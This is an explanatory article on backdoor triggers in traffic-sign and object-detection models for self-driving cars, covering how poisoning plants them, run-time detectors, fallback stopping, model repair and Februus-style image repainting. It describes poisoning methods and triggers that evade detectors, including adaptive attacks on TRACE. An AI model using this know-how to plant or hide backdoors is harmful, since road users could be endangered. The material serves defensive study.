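# Neutralising backdoor triggers at run time in vision systems that cannot stop, such as self-driving cars

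## What a backdoor in a vision model is and how defences are scored

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, object or image change chosen by the attacker. In the standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a traffic-sign recogniser is trained to read ordinary signs about as well as a clean model does, but to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit when the sign has a yellow Post-it note on it. A car that relied on this model might not stop at the junction. Run-time neutralisation means getting the right answer, "stop", from the same backdoored model while it runs, with the note still on the sign and without retraining. Some methods alter the image before the model processes it, which is called input purification, while others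 change the signal inside the model.

Gu and colleagues worked with 8,612 photographs of US signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and a network that finds and classifies the sign in each picture. They tried three stickers as triggers, each roughly the size of a Post-it: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The three backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. These averages obscure some damage. The network with the bomb trigger correctly classified only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. But a buyer who had no such network for comparison would have little reason to be suspicious.

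The stickers in those tests were digital. The group also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This one photograph shows that the attack can work in the street, but not how often it would.

### How the behaviour gets in

A network learns whatever regularities help it fit its labelled examples. Suppose that a small share of the training pictures show a sign with a yellow square on it, and that all of these carry the label "speed limit" whatever the sign really is. The easiest way to fit them is to treat the yellow square as evidence for "speed limit", strong enough to override the rest of the picture. The other examples are honest, so the network learns to read ordinary signs as well. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, express the result as two conditions. Let $f$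 be the backdoored model, $x$ a clean image, $y$ its true label, $A$ the operation that puts the trigger into an image, and $t$ the label the attacker wants:

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(A(x)) = t$$

Ordinary testing only checks the first condition, because a test set of clean images contains no triggers. Inspecting the training data may not help much either. Doan and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of the examples was enough for the attack to work every time. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

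Such a model could end up in a vehicle in several ways. The most direct is outsourced training, where a company sends its data and network design to a contractor and accepts the finished weights if they score well enough on its own clean test images. Another is a pre-trained model that the company downloads and adapts. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs, and the backdoor survived in a weaker form. The new network got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs right but only 61.6% of stickered ones, while a network adapted from a US model without the backdoor got 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of stickered ones right. The third way is poisoned data, which requires no contact between the attacker and the company. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of somebody who puts stickers on real stop signs, hoping that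 pictures of them will end up in a training set.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial patches because both can use a sticker to make a model misread a sign. An adversarial patch works on a model nobody has tampered with, so the attacker has to compute a pattern that exploits an existing weakness. With a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the training first and can then use almost anything as the trigger, even a Post-it. One of Gu and colleagues' experiments shows the difference. They trained a network to give a random wrong answer whenever it saw the yellow square, and it got 1.3% of stickered signs right. A network trained without the backdoor got 82.0% of the same stickered signs right, compared with 90.0% of clean ones. The sticker alone therefore lowers accuracy by about eight points, presumably because it covers part of the sign and looks unfamiliar, and the backdoor accounts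 for the rest of the drop. A defence that switched off the backdoor but left the sticker in the picture would probably not do much better than 82% here.

### Kinds of trigger

Which defences can work depends largely on the trigger. The simplest kind is the local patch, a small block of pixels or a sticker in one place. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) used a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) used 6 by 6, and Doan and colleagues used 8 by 8. The largest has sixteen times the area of the smallest, so two papers that report success against "BadNets" patches may have solved problems of quite different difficulty.

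In a blended attack, the trigger covers the whole image. The attacker mixes in a second picture at low strength; Yu and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon at 10%. A defence therefore has no separate region to cut out and repaint, and Yu and colleagues note that this is why methods that look for a region to mask struggle.

Other whole-image triggers are nearly invisible. WaNet, an attack that appears in most of the recent comparisons, warps the image very slightly, like a print on stretched rubber, and adds no pattern. Faint noise can also serve as a trigger, as can a change confined to certain spatial frequencies (roughly, to details of a certain size).

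The last family uses a different trigger for every image. In ISSBA, for example, a separate network hides a short code in each picture (*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, 2026). The "input-aware" attack goes further and trains the model so that a trigger made for one image does not work on another. Knowing the pixel patterns of past triggers therefore gives a defence little help in detecting new ones. These families overlap, since ISSBA's triggers are also invisible. The standard tests leave out triggers made of light, movement or the layout of a scene.

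Some families of trigger are more plausible than others against a car. Anybody can put a sticker on a sign, but an attacker would most likely need access to the image between the camera and the model to blend a cartoon into the whole of it or warp it by a fraction of a pixel. Doan and colleagues considered only triggers that can physically exist in a scene, while most later papers test all the families and average the results.

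### Three percentages

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model does what the attacker chose. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model gets right. For a defence, what matters is clean accuracy with the defence switched on. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that get their true label. Miah and Bi call this "poisoned accuracy", as does *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026). *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used test suite, calls it "robust accuracy".

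A low attack success rate is easy to mistake for a solved problem. Take ten stop signs that all carry the trigger, and two made-up defences:

| | Read as "speed limit" | Read as "stop" | Read as something else | Attack success rate | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Defence A | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0% | 30% |
| Defence B | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 80% |

Defence A stops the attacker from controlling the car's answer, so it scores perfectly on attack success rate, while defence B scores less well. That protection has some value, but the car still misreads seven out of ten stop signs under defence A.

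Real defences do behave like defence A. Miah and Bi ran ShrinkPad, an older method that shrinks the image and pads it back to size, against SIG, a trigger that lays a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, and the model gave the true label for only 36.1% of triggered images. On German traffic signs the attack success rate was 0.0% and recovered accuracy 3.8%. Clean accuracy in that second test was 8.6%, so the defence had made the model nearly useless on every image, triggered or not. (A collapse that complete suggests that the settings did not suit the model, and it would be unfair to judge ShrinkPad by it.)

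The attack success rate and recovered accuracy cannot add up to more than 100%, as *BackdoorBench* points out. The remainder, shown in the "something else" column, is the share of triggered images given a wrong label other than the attacker's. Across four datasets, it grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to traffic signs (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). *BackdoorBench* attributes this to the larger number of possible wrong labels. Some of the remainder must be ordinary error, since a model without a backdoor gets only 57.8% of Tiny ImageNet right. But ordinary error can't explain the increase from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs, because the model without a backdoor is more accurate on the signs (98.1% against 93.7%). So recovery does seem to be harder on traffic signs, which matter for driving, than on CIFAR-10.

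The same rule can be used to check published numbers. Miah and Bi also tested ZIP, which blurs the image and then has a generative model restore it, against a patch on German traffic signs. They report a recovered accuracy of 60.4% and an attack success rate of 50.6%. These can't both be shares of the same images, even allowing for the few signs whose true label was the attacker's target. Their traffic-sign figures are better treated as rough indications.

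Many papers report too little to make this check. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences of all kinds. About 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported the attack success rate, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Recovered accuracy isn't among the common measures they list, partly because many of the defences try to find or remove a backdoor before anyone uses the model, so they have no triggered inputs to neutralise. Work on run-time neutralisation is stricter. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), for instance, counts a purification as successful only if the model returns the true class.

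None of the three percentages measures how serious a mistake is. Misreading a stop sign as "give way" counts the same as misreading it as "priority road", although the second mistake is more dangerous.

### Two sets of very small images

Most results in this field come from two image datasets. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 43 classes of sign, with about 39,000 training images and 12,630 test images. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of everyday things such as horses, ships and lorries, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Researchers normally use both at 32 by 32 pixels, which is 1,024 pixels per image, while a full-HD video frame has about two million.

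GTSRB is the closer of the two to driving, but it's still not very close. Its images are already cropped around the sign, so the model only has to name it. The images are also small, which makes every defence look fast. At this size, a patch of 8 by 8 pixels covers a sixteenth of the image, so a method that repaints it has little surrounding detail to work from.

Results may not carry over to larger pictures. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even easier set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and more than a million photographs. When they ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, only one combined a low attack success rate with good clean accuracy, and that one screens the data before training. Hardly any of the defences they ran try to correct answers at run time, so the result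 is stronger evidence that small test sets can mislead than that neutralisation fails.

### What the defender knows and has

Papers on run-time defence usually assume that the attacker fully controls training. The defender receives the finished model and doesn't know what the trigger looks like, where it will appear or which label it leads to. The papers differ in their other assumptions, which determine whether a method can be used at all.

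A white-box defender can inspect the model's weights, gradients (how the output responds to small changes) and activations (the numbers that pass between layers). A black-box defender can only give the model images and see its outputs. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use "grey-box" for the cases in between, such as a defender who has some of the parameters or a stand-in model. A carmaker that adapts a downloaded network is a white-box defender, while one that buys a sealed camera module from a supplier may well be a black-box defender.

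A label such as "black-box" doesn't fully specify what else a defender needs. Yu and colleagues assume a black-box defender who has no clean images and doesn't know which inputs carry a trigger, but who has a large image-tagging model that they trust to be free of backdoors. Doan and colleagues' defender has unlabelled clean images and a labelled test set, and uses the model's gradients to find the trigger. Abad and colleagues describe having a set of clean images as a standard assumption at every level of access to the model. Clean images are probably the easiest requirement for a carmaker to meet, as long as they come from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

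It also matters whether the attacker knows about the defence. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of proposed defences had been tested against any kind of adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind.

Ahlers and colleagues describe the driving case most explicitly. Their defender has 100 clean images and can read the model's internal activations, but has no training data, is not allowed to change the weights and has no time for heavy computation. They also assume that a separate detector has already flagged the triggered inputs, and that the car cannot discard those inputs.

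## Why detecting the trigger may not be enough

Some detectors flag triggered inputs very accurately when the trigger is of a kind their designers anticipated. But an alarm only means that the car's reading of a sign is unreliable. The car still has to identify the sign within a few seconds.

### How run-time detectors work

Most of these detectors rely on the trigger overriding the rest of the picture. The defender alters the picture and checks whether the model's answer stays the same when it should change.

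STRIP is the best-known early example. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blended each incoming image with clean images drawn at random and ran the model on every blend. A clean stop sign mixed with a roundabout sign, and then with a no-entry sign, should confuse the model. If the stop sign carries a trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's label with great confidence. The group measured this with the average entropy

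$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

where $N$ is the number of blends, $M$ the number of classes and $y_{n,i}$ the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. Complete certainty gives 0 bits, and a probability spread evenly over four classes gives 2 bits. (Strictly, the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, and not whether the blends agree with each other, but a strong trigger affects both.) An unusually low $H$ raises the alarm.

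The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, by choosing what share of them to flag by mistake. With that share set at 0.5% on German traffic signs, STRIP detected all 2,000 triggered images. Ten blends were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds the model took to classify an image. But the method depends on the trigger working on any image, and Gao and colleagues concede that triggers that work only on certain classes of object can evade it.

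*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) looks for the trigger's position. It uses the model's gradients to find the region that most influenced the answer, then pastes that region onto clean images. If most of those images also change to the suspicious label, the region is probably a trigger. A large harmless region can cause errors just by covering up the clean images, so SentiNet also pastes in noise of the same shape as a control. It caught 96.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 4.6% of clean images. It needs white-box access to the model and works only if the trigger is compact. Februus begins with a similar search but then repaints the region.

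*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler test. It multiplies all the pixel values in an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps them at the maximum, and counts how many of the brightened copies keep the original label. Copies of triggered images mostly keep it. The group scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With 100 clean images per class to calibrate it, SCALE-UP averaged 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on Tiny ImageNet, and slowed the model by only about 5%. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, STRIP scored 0.99 against a BadNets patch but 0.48 against WaNet's warping and 0.50 against ISSBA's hidden codes. SCALE-UP stayed above 0.92 against both WaNet and ISSBA. Guo and colleagues say that their method only filters inputs and leaves the backdoor in the model.

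Object detectors, which find and name every object in a scene, are harder to protect because a backdoor can do more to them. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) built backdoors that rename one object, rename every object, make an object vanish, or produce one that isn't there. They also proposed Detector Cleanse, which applies much the same idea as STRIP to each box the detector draws. It overlays clean features on the object and looks for abnormal entropy.

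The most thorough recent attempt is TRACE, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, presented at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. They object that Detector Cleanse needs to know details of the attack in advance. TRACE needs only the detector's outputs and some public images, and it runs two tests:

- It faintly blends unrelated backgrounds into the picture. The detector's confidence in real objects moves up and down, because detectors lean on context (a car is more believable on a road than in the sky). Its confidence in a false object produced by a trigger barely moves.
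- It pastes a small picture of an easily recognised object, such as a stop sign, at many positions. On a clean image the detector finds the pasted sign almost everywhere. Near a trigger that makes objects vanish, confidence collapses, and it returns when the pasted sign covers the trigger itself.

With $V_{\text{patch}}$ for the variance in the pasting test, $V_{\text{background}}$ for the variance in the background test, and $\sigma$ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the suspicion score is

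$$\text{score}(x) = \sigma(V_{\text{patch}}) - \sigma(V_{\text{background}})$$

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE against seven attacks. They report an AUROC of 0.897 and an F1 score of 0.880 (F1 combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of alarms that are correct), each varying by about 0.04 from attack to attack. Those figures match their results with YOLO, a fast detector common in practice. With DETR, a transformer-based detector, both averages were nearer 0.82. On a set of synthetic traffic-sign scenes with YOLO, the averages were:

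| Method | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.899 | 0.914 |
| Detector Cleanse | 0.680 | 0.651 |
| STRIP | 0.522 | 0.538 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.454 | 0.471 |

Detection methods that do well on cropped signs can drop to chance on whole scenes. TRACE does much better but is slow. Its recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasting, which seems to mean about 80 extra runs of the detector for each image. If each run took 10 milliseconds and the runs went one after another, a car at 50 km/h would travel 11 metres before TRACE finished checking the image. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) describe running TRACE's searches on every input as computationally prohibitive.

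I would also read TRACE's results against adaptive attacks less favourably than its designers do.

 

Zhang and colleagues retrained their backdoors with a penalty for behaviour that TRACE can detect, and they describe TRACE as resistant because the attacks became weaker. At one setting of the penalty, though, the attack that makes objects vanish still worked 75% of the time while TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.58, a trade-off many attackers would accept.

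### What a car can do with a flagged sign

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 50 km/h. The stop sign has the yellow note on it, the model classifies the sign as a speed limit sign, and the detector raises an alarm. What should the car do next?

The simplest response to a detected trigger is to discard the reading, which needs no extra equipment. But a car with no reading of the sign may drive as if there were no sign and run straight through the junction, which is roughly what the attacker wanted. The next video frame doesn't help, because the note is still there. Ahlers and colleagues rule this response out for traffic signs. With an object detector, more can be lost, because TRACE gives one score to the whole image, and discarding the image also discards the detections of any pedestrians in it. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *ODPure* that existing defences for object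 detectors can only discard the suspicious input or the whole model, and that either breaks the continuous stream of detections that driving depends on.

The car could stop instead, but it would need a safe place to stop and perception reliable enough to get there. Its perception may not be reliable, because the alarm may concern the same model that detects other vehicles. A milder response is to treat any flagged sign at a junction as a stop sign, so that the car halts briefly at the line and then continues with care. This is correct if the sign is a stop sign, and otherwise it usually delays the car by only a few seconds. On a fast road, however, stopping for a flagged speed limit sign could cause a rear-end collision.

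A human can take over only if they are ready and have enough time. If the sign becomes legible at 60 metres, the car reaches it in a little over four seconds, which is very little time for a passenger who has been reading a book. A remote operator is also short of time unless the car slows down first, and remote help can also go wrong. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Waymo car that got stuck among traffic cones that weren't blocking its road. The car called for remote help twice, but the help made things worse, and a crew eventually had to drive out. The delay lasted more than ten minutes.

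A map or another sensor is probably the best alternative to recovering the label from the image. If a recent map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can rely on the map. A map doesn't help with temporary signs at roadworks, signs moved since the last survey, or anything that maps don't record, such as pedestrians. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may pick up the octagonal outline of a stop sign but can't read the number on a round speed-limit sign. A second camera model helps only if the attacker didn't poison its training data too, because two models trained on the same poisoned pictures could make the same mistake.

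The remaining option is to recover the true label from the triggered image. The recovery method must work on the trigger in question and finish in time. If it fails, the car may act on a wrong label with no further warning. The main advantage of recovery is that false alarms do little harm, because a good method will usually return the right label for a clean sign flagged by mistake, and the car drives on.

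### False alarms across a fleet

How much that advantage matters depends on how often the detector raises false alarms. A car might read 1,000 signs a day, nearly all of them clean. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten of the clean signs by mistake. If each alarm stopped the car, it would make about ten needless stops a day.

| False-alarm rate | One car, per day | 1,000 cars, per day |
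|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (SentiNet) | 46 | 46,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% (lowest rate preset for STRIP) | 5 | 5,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.001 | 1 |

Ten thousand false alarms a day is about seven a minute. AUROC and F1 scores don't correspond directly to a row of this table, but they give a rough idea of which row applies. For example, a detector with an F1 score of 0.88 flags 12% of clean images if the test set has equal numbers of clean and triggered images and the detector raises as many false alarms as it misses triggers.

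Real triggers are presumably rare, so most alarms would be false. Suppose one sign reading in 100,000 involves a trigger. The fleet of 1,000 cars would then encounter ten triggered signs a day. Even a detector that catches all ten would, with a 1% false-alarm rate, give about a thousand false alarms for every true one. Remote operators would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The published tests are far too small to rule out a false-alarm rate that would matter across a fleet. Gao and colleagues found a threshold that perfectly separated clean from triggered traffic signs, but they used only 2,000 of each. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.15% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 2,000 clean images, and at that rate a fleet that sees a million clean signs a day would have 1,500 false alarms daily. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher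 than one in a million, a company would have to test about three million clean signs without a false alarm.

A car sees each sign in many frames, so it could wait for several alarms before reacting. That would remove random errors, but some errors probably aren't random. Guo and colleagues found that certain classes of clean image keep their label when brightened and so look triggered. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with stop signs, whose uniform colour and shape make detectors recognise them with the steady confidence typical of a trigger. In an extra step, TRACE compares such objects with reference pictures and clears those that look normal. Without such a correction, the same harmless sign could stop every car that passes it.

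### Stopping cars on purpose

A rule that stops the car whenever the detector raises an alarm also makes a new attack possible. Someone who knows the trigger, and could previously use it to make the car misread a sign, can now use it to stop the car at a place and time they choose. SentiNet also flags adversarial patches, including printed ones, so a patch that sets off the detector could stop even a car whose model has no backdoor.

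A denial of service is an attack that makes a service unavailable. Wan and colleagues studied a version they call semantic denial of service, in which ordinary objects near the road make a driving system far too cautious. They targeted the planner, the software that decides whether to drive on, stop or change lane. Their tool, PlanFuzz, places objects where a planner should ignore them and then searches for arrangements that change its decision. It found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

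In one of the Apollo flaws, the planner assumes a car 2.11 metres wide and adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres around every stationary object. If a cardboard box sits just outside the lane on each side, the two margins take 0.8 metres from the lane. The planner then counts a 2.9-metre lane as 2.1 metres wide, which is one centimetre too narrow, and treats it as blocked even though the real gap is still 2.9 metres.

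A stop-on-alarm rule would have a similar weakness and would take less effort to exploit, although Wan and colleagues didn't test backdoor detectors. Anybody can already stop a driverless car by standing in front of it, but a sticker needs nobody present, affects every passing car with the same detector, and looks like ordinary vandalism. Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company could have a commercial motive for such attacks, and point out that a car blocking the road outside a fire station could do serious harm.

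### The case for stopping

There is a good argument that detection is enough, because the vehicle can treat a flagged sign like any other fault. Automated vehicles have to cope with failures of every kind, including broken sensors and crashed computers, and engineers already design a fallback for them. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the end state a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 4, where no human has to be ready to drive, the system must reach that state by itself.

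UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, specifies such a fallback. The system first asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping takes about 24 metres from 50 km/h and about 163 metres from 130 km/h.

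These rules suit the roads they were written for. Regulation 157 applies to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic, so the car rarely has to read a stop sign at a junction. Ten seconds is also a long time in a town, where a car going 50 km/h would travel 139 metres. The manoeuvre is meant for rare events, and the rules barely cover what happens when many cars need it at once.

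On 20 December 2025, a power cut left traffic lights dark across much of San Francisco. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and added to the jams, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that they sometimes asked a human to confirm. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. No attacker was involved, but a popular sticker design or a badly calibrated detector could cause a similar surge in requests.

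Stopping is acceptable when alarms are rare and unlikely to affect many cars at once, when the car can get out of traffic using perception that the alarm doesn't cast doubt on, and when somebody can get it moving again within minutes. A slow shuttle on a private site may well meet all these conditions. A brief halt at a junction is acceptable much more widely. A full stop is a poor response in a live lane on a fast road, on a level crossing, or wherever a stranger can cause it at will. Stopping is still better than driving through a stop sign at speed, so even a car with a good recovery method should keep it as a last resort.

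### Repairing the model beforehand

Ideally, the car would have no backdoor. ODSCAN, a scanner for object detectors, tries to construct a pattern that makes a model misbehave, because such a pattern should be easy to find if a backdoor exists. Zeng and colleagues note that ODSCAN needs access to the model's internals. According to Dunnett and colleagues, it also assumes that the attacker has picked one class of object as the victim, whereas many current attacks work on any class. A positive result only gives the company a reason to reject the model or try to repair it.

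The usual repairs are fine-tuning, which trains the model further on clean images, and pruning, which removes the parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor. Simple versions of both do badly on object detectors. Chan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a second, clean dataset did not remove their backdoors. Dunnett and colleagues tried fine-tuning, pruning and combinations of the two on a traffic-sign dataset, using 100 clean images. After the best of these repairs, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time, and the detector correctly located and identified only 43% of the signs carrying the trigger.

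Their own method, published in May 2026, does much better. It takes a clean image, searches for a small disturbance inside one object's bounding box that makes the detector misclassify or miss that object, and trains the detector to identify the object correctly despite it. They hope these disturbances exploit the same shortcut as the unknown trigger, so that the training weakens both. On traffic signs, the median attack success rate fell to 3.7%, and the share of triggered signs correctly detected rose to 86%. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday scenes, the figures were 16% and 68%.

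The repair is less effective against backdoors that make signs vanish than the averages suggest. In those attacks, the repaired detector still missed 25% of triggered signs, while attacks that changed a sign's label succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The repair also lowered the detector's mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for correct classes and boxes, by up to about a tenth. That loss affects every clean scene the car sees. The method doesn't address triggers that produce false objects.

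Updates need checking as well, because a carmaker that keeps retraining on new road footage gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the training data. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) compares the pattern of activations inside each new version with that of a trusted predecessor, and flags updates that change it more than clean training would. The method classified 95% of updates correctly after one round of retraining and 89% after several. It needs an earlier version that is known to be clean, and a company that bought a backdoored model doesn't have one.

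All of this is worth doing, and a company that can update its cars over the air can repair a fleet much faster than one that has to recall it. But the company has to either suspect a backdoor first or accept the loss of accuracy as a precaution. Pasini and colleagues note that a repaired model also needs regression testing, to check that it still does everything the old one did. Each car runs the old model until the new weights have passed those tests and reached it, and a sealed camera module from a supplier may never get the update.

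## Finding the trigger and repainting the image

While a car is still running the old model, it can repair each picture. If the trigger is a sticker, the most direct approach is to find it, cut it out and paint in what was probably underneath before the model classifies the sign. Doan and colleagues built Februus to do this. It appears to be the first defence designed for systems that have to answer in time and can't refuse an input, and their main example was a self-driving car.

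A backdoor trigger strongly influences the model's answer, and Februus uses that influence to find the trigger. Like SentiNet, it looks for the part of the picture that most influenced the answer.

### A heatmap of the model's reasons

Februus measures this influence with Grad-CAM, a tool that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed to show people which parts of a picture led a network to its answer. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a small grid of numbers that records where a certain pattern occurs in the picture.

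Let $A^k$ be feature map number $k$ in the last convolutional layer, $A^k_{ij}$ its value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ the number of positions in the grid. Let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$ before it converts scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight is the average amount by which the score for $c$ would rise if the values in the map rose slightly. Grad-CAM then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero (the ReLU function):

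$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose a backdoored network has just two feature maps. One responds to flowers and has a weight of 3 for the class "speed limit", and the other responds to the corners of an octagon and has a weight of −1. On a stop sign with a flower sticker in the middle, the weighted sum of the maps is 3 at the flower and −1 at the corners. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the flower remains in the heatmap for "speed limit".

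Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it responds to meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, and still retains their positions, which later layers lose. They added the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of a class. Without it, the heatmaps sometimes covered other things as well.

The heatmap is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks tested. In a test that located objects in ImageNet photographs by drawing a box around the largest hot region, the class was right for 69.6% of images, but both the class and the box were right for 43.5%. A trigger is probably easier to locate than an animal or a car, because it is compact and supplies nearly all the evidence for the attacker's class.

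### One stop sign, step by step

One of the four datasets Doan and colleagues used contains Belgian traffic signs at 224 by 224 pixels. Their trigger there was a flower sticker of 32 by 32 pixels in the middle of the sign, or about 2% of the image. A stop sign with this sticker goes through Februus as follows:

1. The backdoored model classifies the sign as a speed limit.
2. Februus computes the Grad-CAM heatmap for "speed limit" and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The flower should be the hottest part. (The network in this test, ResNet18, normally ends in a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers an area the size of the flower.)
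3. Wherever the heatmap exceeds a threshold, here 0.5, Februus replaces the picture with a plain neutral colour.
4. A generative network paints over the hole.
5. The same backdoored model classifies the repaired picture, this time as a stop sign.

Februus cuts and repaints every image, clean ones included, without trying to decide whether a trigger is present.

The threshold in step 3 determines how much of the picture Februus removes. A lower threshold removes a larger area, which is more likely to contain the whole trigger but also includes more of the sign. The defender has no triggered images to tune the threshold on, so Doan and colleagues tuned it once for each dataset on clean, labelled images. They removed as much of the image as they could while keeping the loss in accuracy after repainting below 2%. The thresholds were 0.5 for Belgian signs, 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and a face dataset,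 and 0.8 for German signs.

Leaving a hole in the picture reduced the model's accuracy by up to 10%, so Doan and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to fill it in. In such a network, a generator produces pictures while one or more discriminators learn to tell them from real ones, and each side improves by competing with the other. Februus has two discriminators. The global one evaluates the whole picture so that the repainted region fits the scene, and the local one evaluates only that region so that its details are sharp.

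For training, they cut holes of random shape and position out of clean pictures, where the missing content is known. If $x$ is the original picture, $M$ the region cut out (1 inside the hole and 0 elsewhere) and $G(x, M)$ the generator's repair, the first part of the generator's loss is the error inside the hole:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| M \odot (G(x, M) - x) \big\|_2$$

The rest of the loss penalises repairs that either discriminator classifies as fake, and the weight of this penalty is adjustable. Training requires no labels, so a carmaker could train the generator on ordinary road footage.

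The stop sign is an easy case for the generator. The flower hides the middle of the word, but the octagon, the red background and the outer letters are still visible. Even a rough repair would probably be recognisable, since few other signs look like a stop sign.

### How well Februus works

Doan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in each dataset and added the stickers digitally. Without Februus, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. With it, they report:

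| Images | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus | Recovered accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% | 0.25% |
| German signs | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% | 0.00% |
| Belgian signs | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% | 0.12% |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% | 0.00% |

With Februus, the model does almost as well on triggered images as it does on clean ones without any defence, which is remarkable. But accuracy on clean images fell by 1.65 points for German traffic signs and 1.44 for Belgian ones, so the abstract's claim of no performance loss on clean or triggered images isn't right for traffic signs. These drops increase the number of mistakes by about half. A car that reads 1,000 clean German signs a day would misread about 49 instead of 32.

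Oddly, Februus does better on triggered signs than on clean ones, probably because the heatmap on a triggered sign highlights the trigger, which isn't needed to read the sign. On a clean speed-limit sign, the most influential part of the picture is presumably the number, so Februus cuts out some of the number and the generator has to reconstruct it. A gated version that repaired only the images flagged by a detector would avoid most of this loss of accuracy on clean signs.

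Images with larger stickers are harder to restore. Doan and colleagues gradually enlarged the Post-it on German signs, and accuracy after repainting began to fall once the Post-it covered more than 14% of the image. At 25%, the attack success rate was still 1.93%, but the model read just 80.61% of the signs correctly. Februus still found the trigger, but the generator had to repaint too much of the image. Doan and colleagues point out that a sticker this large would be conspicuous on a real sign.

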